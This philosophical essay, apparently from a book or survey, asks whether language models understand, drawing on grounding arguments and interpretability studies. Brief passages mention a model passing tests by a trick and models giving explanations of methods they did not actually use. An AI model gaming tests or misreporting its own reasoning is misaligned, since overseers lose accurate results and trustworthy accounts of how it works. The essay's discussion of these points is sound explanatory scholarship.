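If Searle's Chinese room argument is right, nothing people could learn about a program would establish that it understands, even though some cite the argument as a reason to look inside a machine before crediting it with understanding. Searle considers a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, then imagines a man doing the same thing by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. He thinks there would still be no understanding, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings without the brain's power to produce mental states. By his reasoning, no circuit that researchers find in a language model could be enough for understanding either.

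On Searle's view, the relevant evidence would be that a machine's hardware has causal powers equal to the brain's. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have these powers, and compares this to asking whether something chemically unlike chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But we could test a substitute for chlorophyll by measuring the sugar and oxygen it produced, and Searle offers no comparable measurement for understanding.

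Searle thinks it would be rational to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved just like a person if we knew nothing else about it, but that we should stop once we learned it was merely running a formal program. On his view, learning about the program can defeat an attribution but never support one. Anyone who asks for evidence that a language model performs the right computations must disagree with Searle and think that some computations would support attributing understanding.

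### "It only predicts the next word"

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. So all it does is predict tokens.
3. Predicting tokens does not require understanding.
4. So a language model does not understand anything.

This is close to the argument in Vannacci's letter to Nature, and it goes wrong at the second step. The training objective determines how an output is scored but not how the model arrives at it, as the networks trained on clock arithmetic showed. A model could learn to continue "2 + 2 =" by storing the answer, but it is very unlikely to have seen "4,817 × 263 =". If it can reliably continue sums like this with the right number, here 1,266,871, something in it must be computing the product. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave descendants, but it has produced eyes that see and hearts that pump blood, so animals do more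 than reproduce.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner call this kind of mistake the *redescription fallacy*. It means denying that a system has an ability merely because the system also has a simpler description. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and a brain can think even though it is a collection of firing neurons. Their 2026 survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, adds that the premise about training is incomplete because it leaves out the later training on human ratings.

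The fallacy charge defeats the argument but gives us no reason to think that language models understand. The description "hammers striking strings" fits random noise as well as music. Millière and Buckner accept that a simple description could rule out an ability if someone showed that nothing fitting the description could have it. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind on what a transformer can compute in one pass through its layers. But these limits do not apply directly to the systems people use, because models that write out intermediate steps before answering can solve some problems that are beyond a single pass.

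A more careful sceptic says that language models succeed only on problems close to their training examples and fail on those with a new structure. If this were true of a model, we would have good reason to doubt that it understands the subject. But the claim doesn't follow from the training objective, since a model that had learned a general method would also predict tokens well. The sceptic has to support it with experiments on trained models.

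### Words without a world

In an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that he differed from Searle in three ways. He asked how a machine's symbols could mean anything, whether or not the machine understood them. He aimed only at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks. And he thought the problem had a solution. The paper argues that a similar problem arises for language models, which are neural networks, when they learn only from text.

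In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models with a story about an octopus. Two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It gets by with small talk. Then the other islander invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it worked and how to improve it. Later, with an angry bear chasing her, she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what coconuts, bears or sticks are, so it can neither try out the catapult nor help with the bear. Their argument runs as follows:

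1. To know what words mean, one must know how they connect to things outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives the forms of words and nothing else.
3. Nobody can learn the connections from the forms alone.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

The octopus fails partly because it has seen so little text. Language models are trained on text about bear attacks and catapults, and current ones give sensible advice on both, so useless advice in an emergency is no longer a good illustration of what they lack. Bender and Koller can reply that even a helpful octopus would only produce suitable forms, and the islander would supply the meaning. But then no answer from the octopus could be evidence that it knows what bears are, and the argument rests entirely on its premises.

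Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question the first premise. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", although nobody can point to justice and no perpetual motion machine exists. In their view, such terms get their meaning from their place in a network of related concepts, and text contains a lot of information about that network. For instance, a model could learn from text that a perpetual motion machine would need no fuel. This argument is more persuasive for abstract terms than for concrete ones such as "bear". Millière and Buckner also ask whether the correlations a model learns are the inferences that give a concept its role or only resemble them.

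### What makes a word refer?

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) dispute the second premise. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and you get a text message with the same words from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this result. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which made the same mistake. So he can refer to Peano without having met him or knowing anything of substance about him.

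Luke succeeds in referring to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and on that planet would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids because each word's history led back to a different one. Putnam also observed that many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because they rely on experts to identify them.

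If this is right, text is more than a collection of forms, because each word has a history that connects it to the world, whether or not the reader knows that history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words could refer to things if the model belongs to our linguistic community. They think its ordinary use of language gives some reason to say it belongs, but they do not claim to have settled the matter.

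One objection is that a speaker must *intend* to use a name for whatever other people use it for. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that history helps to fix reference but points out that someone can have this intention while knowing almost nothing about the thing named. Luke's ignorance therefore does not show that intentions are unnecessary. Others have tried to explain reference without them. As Millière and Buckner report, Steffen Koch argues that a language model's design can take the place of an intention by making the model's use of a name continue the use in its training text, while Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough.

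Even if the model's words refer, this is a small step towards understanding. Luke's message refers to Peano, but Luke understands almost nothing about him. The words on a photocopy also refer to things, but the photocopier understands nothing. Causal history is therefore a reason to reject the charge that a model's outputs are meaningless marks, but not a reason to reject Bender and Koller's claim that the model has not learned what they mean. Mandelkern and Linzen note this difference themselves.

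### Images, tools and training on success

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model's internal states as well as its words. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including links to the senses and to other words, and argue that the important one here is reference to things in the world. According to theories they draw on, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the *function* of doing so. The function makes mistakes possible. If something in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees, we can say that it wrongly signals a fly when a bee goes past, because evolution favoured it for helping frogs catch flies.

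For a language model, training takes the place of evolution. Pretraining favours internal states that help predict text, which may give them functions that concern only text. But suppose people often write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and human raters mark this answer down because the capital is Canberra. Training on their ratings favours internal states that help the model describe the world accurately. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can be enough for those states to represent the world, though they do not claim it is enough for understanding. One weakness of this route is that raters can only reward what they believe, so if they shared the mistake about Sydney, training would reinforce it.

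Bender and Koller's second premise does not hold for models that also learn from images. Such models can match a picture of a bear with the word "bear", which the octopus could never do. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, however, that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference to the world. A model trained to match pictures with captions might learn only which captions tend to go with which pixel patterns. Searle would add that pixels, like words, reach the model as numbers. But signals from the eye reach the human brain as nerve impulses, so receiving images in coded form does not by itself show that a system lacks contact with what it sees.

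Developers now also train models on whether their actions succeed, for example whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Training then strengthens internal states according to the outcome, not a person's opinion of the answer. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about human ratings, this should be an even more direct way for internal states to acquire a function that concerns the world. That function would mostly concern files, programs and websites, not things like the taste of apples. A model can also learn to pass the tests by a trick, in which case its internal states may track the tests rather than the problem itself.

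The grounding argument is therefore strongest against a model that has learned only to predict text, and few people now use such a model on its own. The argument still has some force for words like "bitter" and "itch", if understanding them requires more than knowing what people say about them and when they say it.

### Missing parts

1. Understanding requires a certain part, such as a lasting memory or a body.
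2. Language models lack that part.
3. So language models do not understand.

Anyone who makes this kind of argument has to defend both premises, and the second may be true of a language model but false of an agent built around one. An agent here is a model together with software that lets it use tools, store information and work on a task over many steps. The table compares the two. In some theories of consciousness, a *global workspace* is a central store that makes information available to many specialised parts of the mind.

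| Part | Language model on its own | Typical current agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Weights stay fixed after training; nothing carries over between conversations | Can save notes and retrieve them later |
| Recurrence (feedback loops) | None while it calculates a single token, but each new token goes back in as input | The same, plus results from tools and earlier steps |
| Global workspace | No, on most researchers' view | Perhaps a rough equivalent in shared notes, which is open to dispute |
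| Body | No | Usually no, unless it controls a robot |

Whether an AI system has lasting memory may depend on whether we mean the model alone or an agent that keeps notes. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. If they are right, an agent's notes may count as its memory even though the model's weights never change. In any case, lasting memory matters much less for understanding a sentence than for coming to understand something over several weeks. People whose brain injuries stop them forming new memories can still follow what someone is saying to them.

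The requirement for recurrence and a global workspace comes mainly from theories of consciousness. Millière and Buckner report broad agreement that language models lack both, which is one reason most researchers think current models are probably not conscious. Their absence counts against understanding only if understanding requires consciousness, as Searle believes. Someone might instead think recurrence matters because feedback loops let a system work through a problem in stages. Models that write out their reasoning can do this, with the text serving as the loop. But Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the written steps can be illogical even when the final answer is right, so we should not assume the text describes how the model solved the problem.

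Understanding what it is like to be tired or to lose one's balance may well require a body, but it is much harder to see why understanding prime numbers or the causes of a war would. The claim that all understanding requires a body would need support from a theory on which all thought depends on bodily experience, and cognitive scientists disagree about whether any such theory is true.

### Explaining the evidence away

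*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines what arguments like these have in common. It starts from the position that if something seems to reason, answer questions and give advice, we have some reason to think it has a mind until we learn otherwise. Sceptics can try to defeat that reason by showing that the behaviour breaks down when the task changes slightly. They can also try to explain the behaviour by how the system came to produce it, which the paper calls the *etiological* strategy.

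Their doubts about the first way largely match those of Millière and Rathkopf. They add that people fail in surprisingly similar ways. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on his injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. Similarly, many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and we do not conclude that they cannot reason.

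The etiological arguments fall into four groups. Each argument is based on either a model's training or its mechanism, and is meant to show either that mental states are *superfluous* in explaining the model's behaviour or that something *excludes* them.

| | Mental states are superfluous | Mental states are excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Because of training | A model describes feelings because its training text did, so we need not suppose it has any | Only a speaker who learned to talk by working out what others meant can understand language |
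| Because of the mechanism | A model's statements come from predicting tokens, so we need not suppose it believes them | Only something with a body can feel pain, and multiplying numbers involves no body |

An explanation based on how a model is built and trained makes mental states superfluous only if it competes with the mental explanation and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues think that both conditions are hard to meet. A description of someone's neurons does not usually compete with the explanation that she left because she was bored. And as Queloz and Beckmann said of such descriptions, "it predicts tokens" fits both success and failure, so we can't use it to predict which will occur. If a model understands other people's false beliefs, however, we can expect it to do well on new problems about them.

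A sceptic who argues that the way language models are built or trained rules out mental states must show that mental states require a certain history or component, and that language models lack it. The first claim is usually disputed. The second can also be hard to show, because a model might have learned to represent what its readers think and want, either from human writing or from training on human ratings.

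Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither kind of argument is decisive, and they are right about the general versions. But a sceptic doesn't always need a decisive argument, because an explanation from training can weaken one piece of evidence, such as a model's textbook definition, without ruling out understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues accept something like this for reports of conscious experience, where they think training does offer a competing explanation.

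### A modest attribution

Grzankowski and colleagues defend *modest inflationism*, the view that we may sometimes credit language models with mental states such as belief, desire and knowledge, but should be much more cautious about consciousness and moral agency. Some plausible theories explain belief, desire and knowledge in undemanding terms. According to Fodor, for example, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and that affects reasoning and action in the way beliefs do. Human beliefs may also involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, so Grzankowski and colleagues call the leaner state "F-belief". They argue that it would still be a genuine mental state, not just a new use of the word "belief".

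They also treat how readily people talk about what chatbots believe as some evidence about what "belief" means. This is the weakest part of their case. In a survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. If everyday attributions are evidence about belief, it is hard to see why they aren't also evidence about consciousness. The distinction between demanding and undemanding states has to come from theories of those states, because popular usage can do little to support it.

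How demanding understanding is depends on the account. On Woodward's or Hills's, it might be undemanding, since it consists in being able to answer certain questions or handle certain explanations. On Zagzebski's, it would be very demanding, because it requires awareness of one's own understanding. F-belief falls in between. It requires an internal state that represents something and guides what the system does, but not consciousness or a body. A conversation can suggest that a model has such a state, but to confirm it, researchers would have to find the state and show that changing it changes the model's behaviour in the right way.

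## What has been found inside language models that bears on understanding?

Most mechanistic evidence about language models comes from a field called mechanistic interpretability. Beckmann and Queloz sort the field's main findings into three tiers, according to what a model has learned to connect:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions and appearances of one thing.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things into facts, and sometimes keeps track of the facts as they change.
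- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

A sailor might recognise high water in any harbour, know that it came at noon today, and grasp how the moon's position affects the times. Beckmann and Queloz count all three as understanding because each involves grasping connections.

### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

A text may name the Golden Gate Bridge or describe it as an orange bridge in San Francisco, in English or Japanese. Much the same information helps to predict what comes next in each case, so training favours a model that treats these references alike. The model can do this with a *feature*, a direction in the space of the vectors that pass through its layers. If a token's vector points strongly in the bridge direction, the model is representing the text as being about the bridge.

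Models seem to have many more features than neurons, the single units whose activity makes up a vector. This is possible because the directions that represent features can overlap slightly, and few features matter at any one time. A text about the Eiffel Tower, for example, rarely involves quantum physics. Each neuron therefore takes part in many features, so examining neurons one by one reveals little. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic separated the features of the model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce the model's internal activity using only a few of its many units at a time. Each unit tends to represent one feature, and researchers work out which by looking at the inputs that activate it.

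As Beckmann and Queloz recount, Templeton and colleagues tested whether one of these features represented the Golden Gate Bridge. It was *sensitive* to the bridge, becoming active for descriptions of it in different languages and for pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also have passed that test, so they checked that it was *specific*, and found that it reached its highest activity only when the bridge was present. They then tested its *causal effect* by setting its activity to ten times its normal maximum, which made Claude steer every conversation towards the bridge. When asked about its physical form, Claude replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of saying that it was an AI without one.

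The causal test shows that the feature affects the rest of the model. But the test set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, which it never reaches in ordinary use, so the result is better evidence of what the feature represents than of what it does at normal strength. A feature is also very little understanding on its own, since a tourist could recognise the bridge in photographs without knowing which city it is in.

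### From Dallas to Austin

To recall which city the bridge is in, a model needs a connection between features. The small network in each layer can provide one, because its weights can turn activity in the bridge direction into activity in the San Francisco direction. Researchers have interfered with different parts of language models and found that recalling facts depends mostly on these small networks. Several routes can contribute to one answer. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" strengthen features for both basketball and football, while the name strengthens basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

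A model might have stored a fact like this as a single association, so a question that requires two facts is more revealing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models at the time. They traced which features activated which others as the model answered a particular prompt. They then tested the resulting diagram by strengthening or suppressing features.

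*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how a model answered a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A learned association leading directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" would not explain this change, because it has no step that depends on the state. The paper also traces other circuits, including ones for medical diagnosis, refusing unsafe requests and planning rhymes in verse.

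### A board that the model never saw

Unlike facts about capitals, which rarely change, the position in a board game changes with every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc that was black three moves ago may now be white, so nobody can read the position directly off the list of moves.

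In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves almost without fail. When the researchers removed all games with a particular opening from the training data, about a quarter of the possible games, the model still produced legal moves in games with that opening, so it had not simply memorised games.

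The researchers then used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. Simple probes, which look for a single direction, did badly. More complex ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. A critic could object that the complex probes might be computing the state of each square themselves instead of reading it from the model. With enough effort, someone could train a classifier to find the jet stream in the raw numbers of a climate simulation that has no variable for it, and nobody would conclude that the simulation understands jet streams.

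Neel Nanda and colleagues soon weakened this objection. They looked for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Simple probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly. Storing the board this way makes sense for a model that has to predict both players' moves, because the rule for a legal move is then the same on every turn.

Both teams also flipped or erased discs on the board stored inside the model, and the model then began to produce moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with Li's story of a crow that listens to two people calling out their Othello moves and then begins to call out legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch, arranged like the board. If they rearrange the seeds and the crow's next call fits the new arrangement, it is hard to deny that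 the crow uses the seeds to keep track of the game.

Later studies support the finding but also complicate it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar internal representations of the board in larger and more recent models. But Nanda's team had noticed that the model relied less on its board representation towards the end of a game, when few moves remain and simpler rules may be enough. Other researchers found many such rules in Othello-GPT. Some apply only when a particular square has just been played. Some neurons also track how far the game has gone and make moves that are common at that stage more likely.

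### From memorising sums to computing them

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a model that carry out an identifiable computation. One of the simplest helps a model repeat patterns. Suppose a text has mentioned "Michael Jordan" and the word "Michael" comes up again. One attention step has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and a later step finds that mark and makes "Jordan" more likely as the next word. The circuit works equally well for names that weren't in the model's training data, so it is a general procedure, though it hardly amounts to understanding.

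Beckmann and Queloz find principled understanding in a network that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 on clock arithmetic, using a dial of 113 numbers. At first the network memorised its training data, getting every sum in it right but doing badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its score on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, a sudden change that researchers call "grokking".

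The method it had learned is easier to follow on an ordinary clock. To compute 5 + 9, treat each hour as a turn of 30 degrees, so that 5 is 150 degrees and 9 is 270 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full circle and 60 degrees more, so the answer is 2. The network does not store angles, however. For each number it stores a horizontal position, which is the cosine of the angle, and a vertical position, which is the sine:

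- for 5, cos 150° = −0.87 and sin 150° = 0.5
- for 9, cos 270° = 0 and sin 270° = −1

It combines these by multiplying and adding, in the way that schoolbook trigonometry prescribes:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87

The point with these coordinates lies at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The full turn needs no separate step, because 420 degrees and 60 degrees are the same place on a circle.

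The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. On the twelve-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, but on a dial of 113 numbers the neighbours would score above 0.99. To separate the right answer from its neighbours, the network makes the same calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds the scores. On the twelve-hour clock, adding one circle that turns five times as fast helps a lot.

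| Possible answer | Normal circle | Circle five times as fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads its nearest rival by 1 and not by 0.13. The real network used five speeds.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. Disabling the circuit left only the memorised answers, while disabling everything else showed how well the circuit did alone. The circuit had formed gradually, well before the score on new sums jumped. The score jumped when a penalty on large weights led training to remove the memorised answers.

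Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for understanding. It certainly does well on Wilkenfeld's account, since a short, general procedure has replaced a long list, but it does less well on others. The network cannot explain its answers, which Hills would require. It also cannot answer a Woodward-style question about what would happen if the dial had 114 numbers, because it performs one fixed task and has no way to receive that question.

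### When different insides give the same answers

The "Clock" networks in the earlier comparison used the method just described. The "Pizza" method has a weakness because it works from midpoints, and pairs with different sums can share a midpoint. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

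*The Clock and the Pizza* used this weakness to tell the networks apart. A Pizza network should be less confident the closer its two numbers are to opposite each other, and the network without ordinary attention showed this pattern. When the researchers left it only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain distances between the numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that lie opposite each other on one circle may lie close together on another. The Clock network got every answer right with three circles, and the distance between the numbers made no difference.

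Which method a network uses matters very little to whether it understands clock arithmetic. Both methods are general, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* finds that both networks narrow down the answer by combining groups of neurons, each of which picks out a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. The networks are like Block's two species of Martians, whose minds work differently although neither is stupid.

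Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe a difference that should matter more. They compare networks that produce the same picture, some found through an open-ended search and others trained conventionally. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce "fractured" representations, in which separate mechanisms do a job that one reusable mechanism could have done. They have not shown that this is generally true of large language models.

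One version of EQUATION, the program for falling objects, stores the strength of gravity once. Another has a hundred copies of the formula for different ranges of time, each with its own copy of the number. The two versions give identical answers on Earth. To adapt them to the Moon, a programmer changes one number in the first but has to find and change all hundred in the second. Missing a few would leave the program using Earth's gravity for some ranges of time and the Moon's for others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent in what we observe and still differ when someone intervenes.

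### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan, based on taxi records. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. A model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys, and nearly every turn it proposed was legal. A probe could read the current intersection from the model's internal activity 91% of the time, so by the standards of the Othello work, the model seemed to have a map.

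The researchers suspected that legal moves prove very little. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full, a program that picks columns at random, without knowing the position, will nearly always make a legal move because columns are rarely full. So they added a consistency test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations for two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1, while a model trained on random routes scored 0.50.

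They also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. The map for the random-route model included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers across other streets. A true map with random mistakes added at the same rate looked much closer to Manhattan, so random mistakes do not explain these streets. They then replaced some of the models' turns with other legal turns picked at random. The table shows the share of journeys that still reached the destination by a valid route.

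| Routes in training | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with distances varied at random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The model trained on shortest routes was thus useless to a driver who often had to turn off the planned route. But the model trained on random routes handled detours very well, even though its map, the one Vafa and colleagues chose to display, was impossible. An incoherent map did not always make a model fragile, so a model's handling of detours has to be tested directly.

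Othello gives a similar result. Li's team trained one version of its model on random legal games and another on expert games. The expert version's choices depended on squares all over the board, which Beckmann and Queloz take as a sign that it grasped the position as a whole. Yet when different openings led to the same board, it mostly failed to treat them alike, and it failed immediately when Vafa's team forced unexpected moves on it. The version trained on random games did well on both tests.

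These results complicate the idea that looking inside a model corrects false impressions from its behaviour. The probes had been encouraging, but tests that used only the models' outputs revealed the problem. The researchers did need a clear idea of what a map is to design those tests.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler discovered in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to

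m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. If the distance halves, the force becomes four times as strong. The law also applies to falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not explain.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict forces, reasoning that a model that already used Newton's law internally should learn this easily. Its force predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best fitted those predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made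 physical sense. In one, the force depended only on a single mass, not on distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to another model, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

In the same study, models that had learned Othello were trained to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real boards. The models had recovered enough of the board for their original training task, but often no more.

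Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to design choices. The earlier model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so that at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any other two. Liu and colleagues gave their models ordinary numbers instead. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time step Δt

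next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends on where the planet is now. With only two positions available, simple probes could read the gravitational force from the model's activity almost perfectly. With a hundred, they read the force less well, but could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. Predictions were also more accurate with a hundred positions, since fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of small errors.

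Liu and colleagues call the ellipse-fitting models curve-fitters and reserve true scientific understanding for those that represent force. This seems too harsh on Kepler, who understood something about orbits without knowing why they are ellipses. Their evidence is also weaker than the evidence on Othello, because they used probes to read the force and the ellipse but did not change either to see whether the predictions changed. But they do show that architecture can be informative, since knowing how many past positions a model could use would have helped someone guess whether it had learned something like Newton's method or Kepler's.

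### Adding with rules of thumb

A network trained only on clock arithmetic may well find a neat method, but a language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one part's activity with its activity on 21 + 17. If the answer changed a lot, that part mattered. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the parts they found accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic, and only about 1.5% of the neurons in the later layers were needed.

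Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when a number was even. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them each raise the probability of 158 a little, which makes it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test this explanation, they switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule, and accuracy fell more on problems where the rule applied than on others.

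They conclude that the models neither memorised the answers nor used a robust algorithm. But rough rules can combine into a sound method, and Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to one when it adds 36 and 59. Beckmann and Queloz report that one part of the model estimates the sum at around 92, while other parts compute that its last digit is 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five, whether or not the sum appeared in the training data.

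When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct way to add, but not the way the model had done it. The model probably learned to add by practising on its training text and learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing in training required the two to match. The explanation is therefore poor evidence about the model's own mechanism, but on Hills's account it still counts in favour of the model's understanding addition, provided the model can apply the method to new sums.

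### Why a yes or no is often the wrong answer

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, vary greatly in ability and seldom interact. Work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) supports this picture. They distinguished weights that matter a little for many inputs from weights that matter a lot for only a few. Removing the specialised weights made a model much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely spared its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a passage it was given.

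Finding a good mechanism in a model does not settle whether the model understands, because other mechanisms can override it. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of syllogisms, arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". But other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are believable, and they can overpower this circuit. A model may accept a valid argument about apples and fruit but reject an equally valid one in which some apples are institutions. It would be misleading to say that this model does not understand syllogisms, since it contains a circuit that handles them properly, but saying that it does would also mislead anyone who then relied on it when the premises are strange.

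People also use shortcuts, and they are more easily persuaded by arguments with believable conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. They grant that some models have features that track their confidence, but regard these as scattered checks rather than general control. Their evidence comes mostly from models released before 2026, and newer models that reason at length before answering may correct more of their own shortcuts. The written reasoning of these models is not enough to show whether they do, because a model can describe a method it did not use.

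A more useful question is which mechanism produces the answers in a particular range of cases, and how far beyond the training examples it keeps working. Even this question has a complete answer only for small networks and a few behaviours of larger ones. In a July 2026 review, Keller and Eisenmann judge that the field is still far from explaining everything language models can do.

The mechanism that matters may also lie outside the model. An agent with a calculator may never use the model's own method of adding 36 and 59. Its sums will then be as reliable as the calculator and the numbers it enters. But if it types 590 instead of 59 and gets 626, a rough internal estimate of 92 could help it notice the mistake.

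## How far can findings about a model's insides be trusted?

The claim that a language model keeps track of an Othello board, or adds numbers in a particular way, rests on a series of inferences. Researchers record activity inside the model and infer that it contains some piece of information. They then argue that the model uses this information, and that it does so in a specific way. To conclude that the model understands something, they must also explain why working this way amounts to understanding. Each inference can fail even if the ones before it were sound.

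### Did the probe find the information or learn it?

To find out whether a model distinguishes nouns from verbs, researchers might train a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the model's internal activity. But that activity nearly always reveals which word the model is processing, so a powerful probe could memorise that "table" is a noun even if nothing in the model separates nouns from verbs.

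Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for whether probes are memorising labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to sort words into 45 parts of speech using internal activity from ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "table" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe could do well on them only by memorising.

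| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

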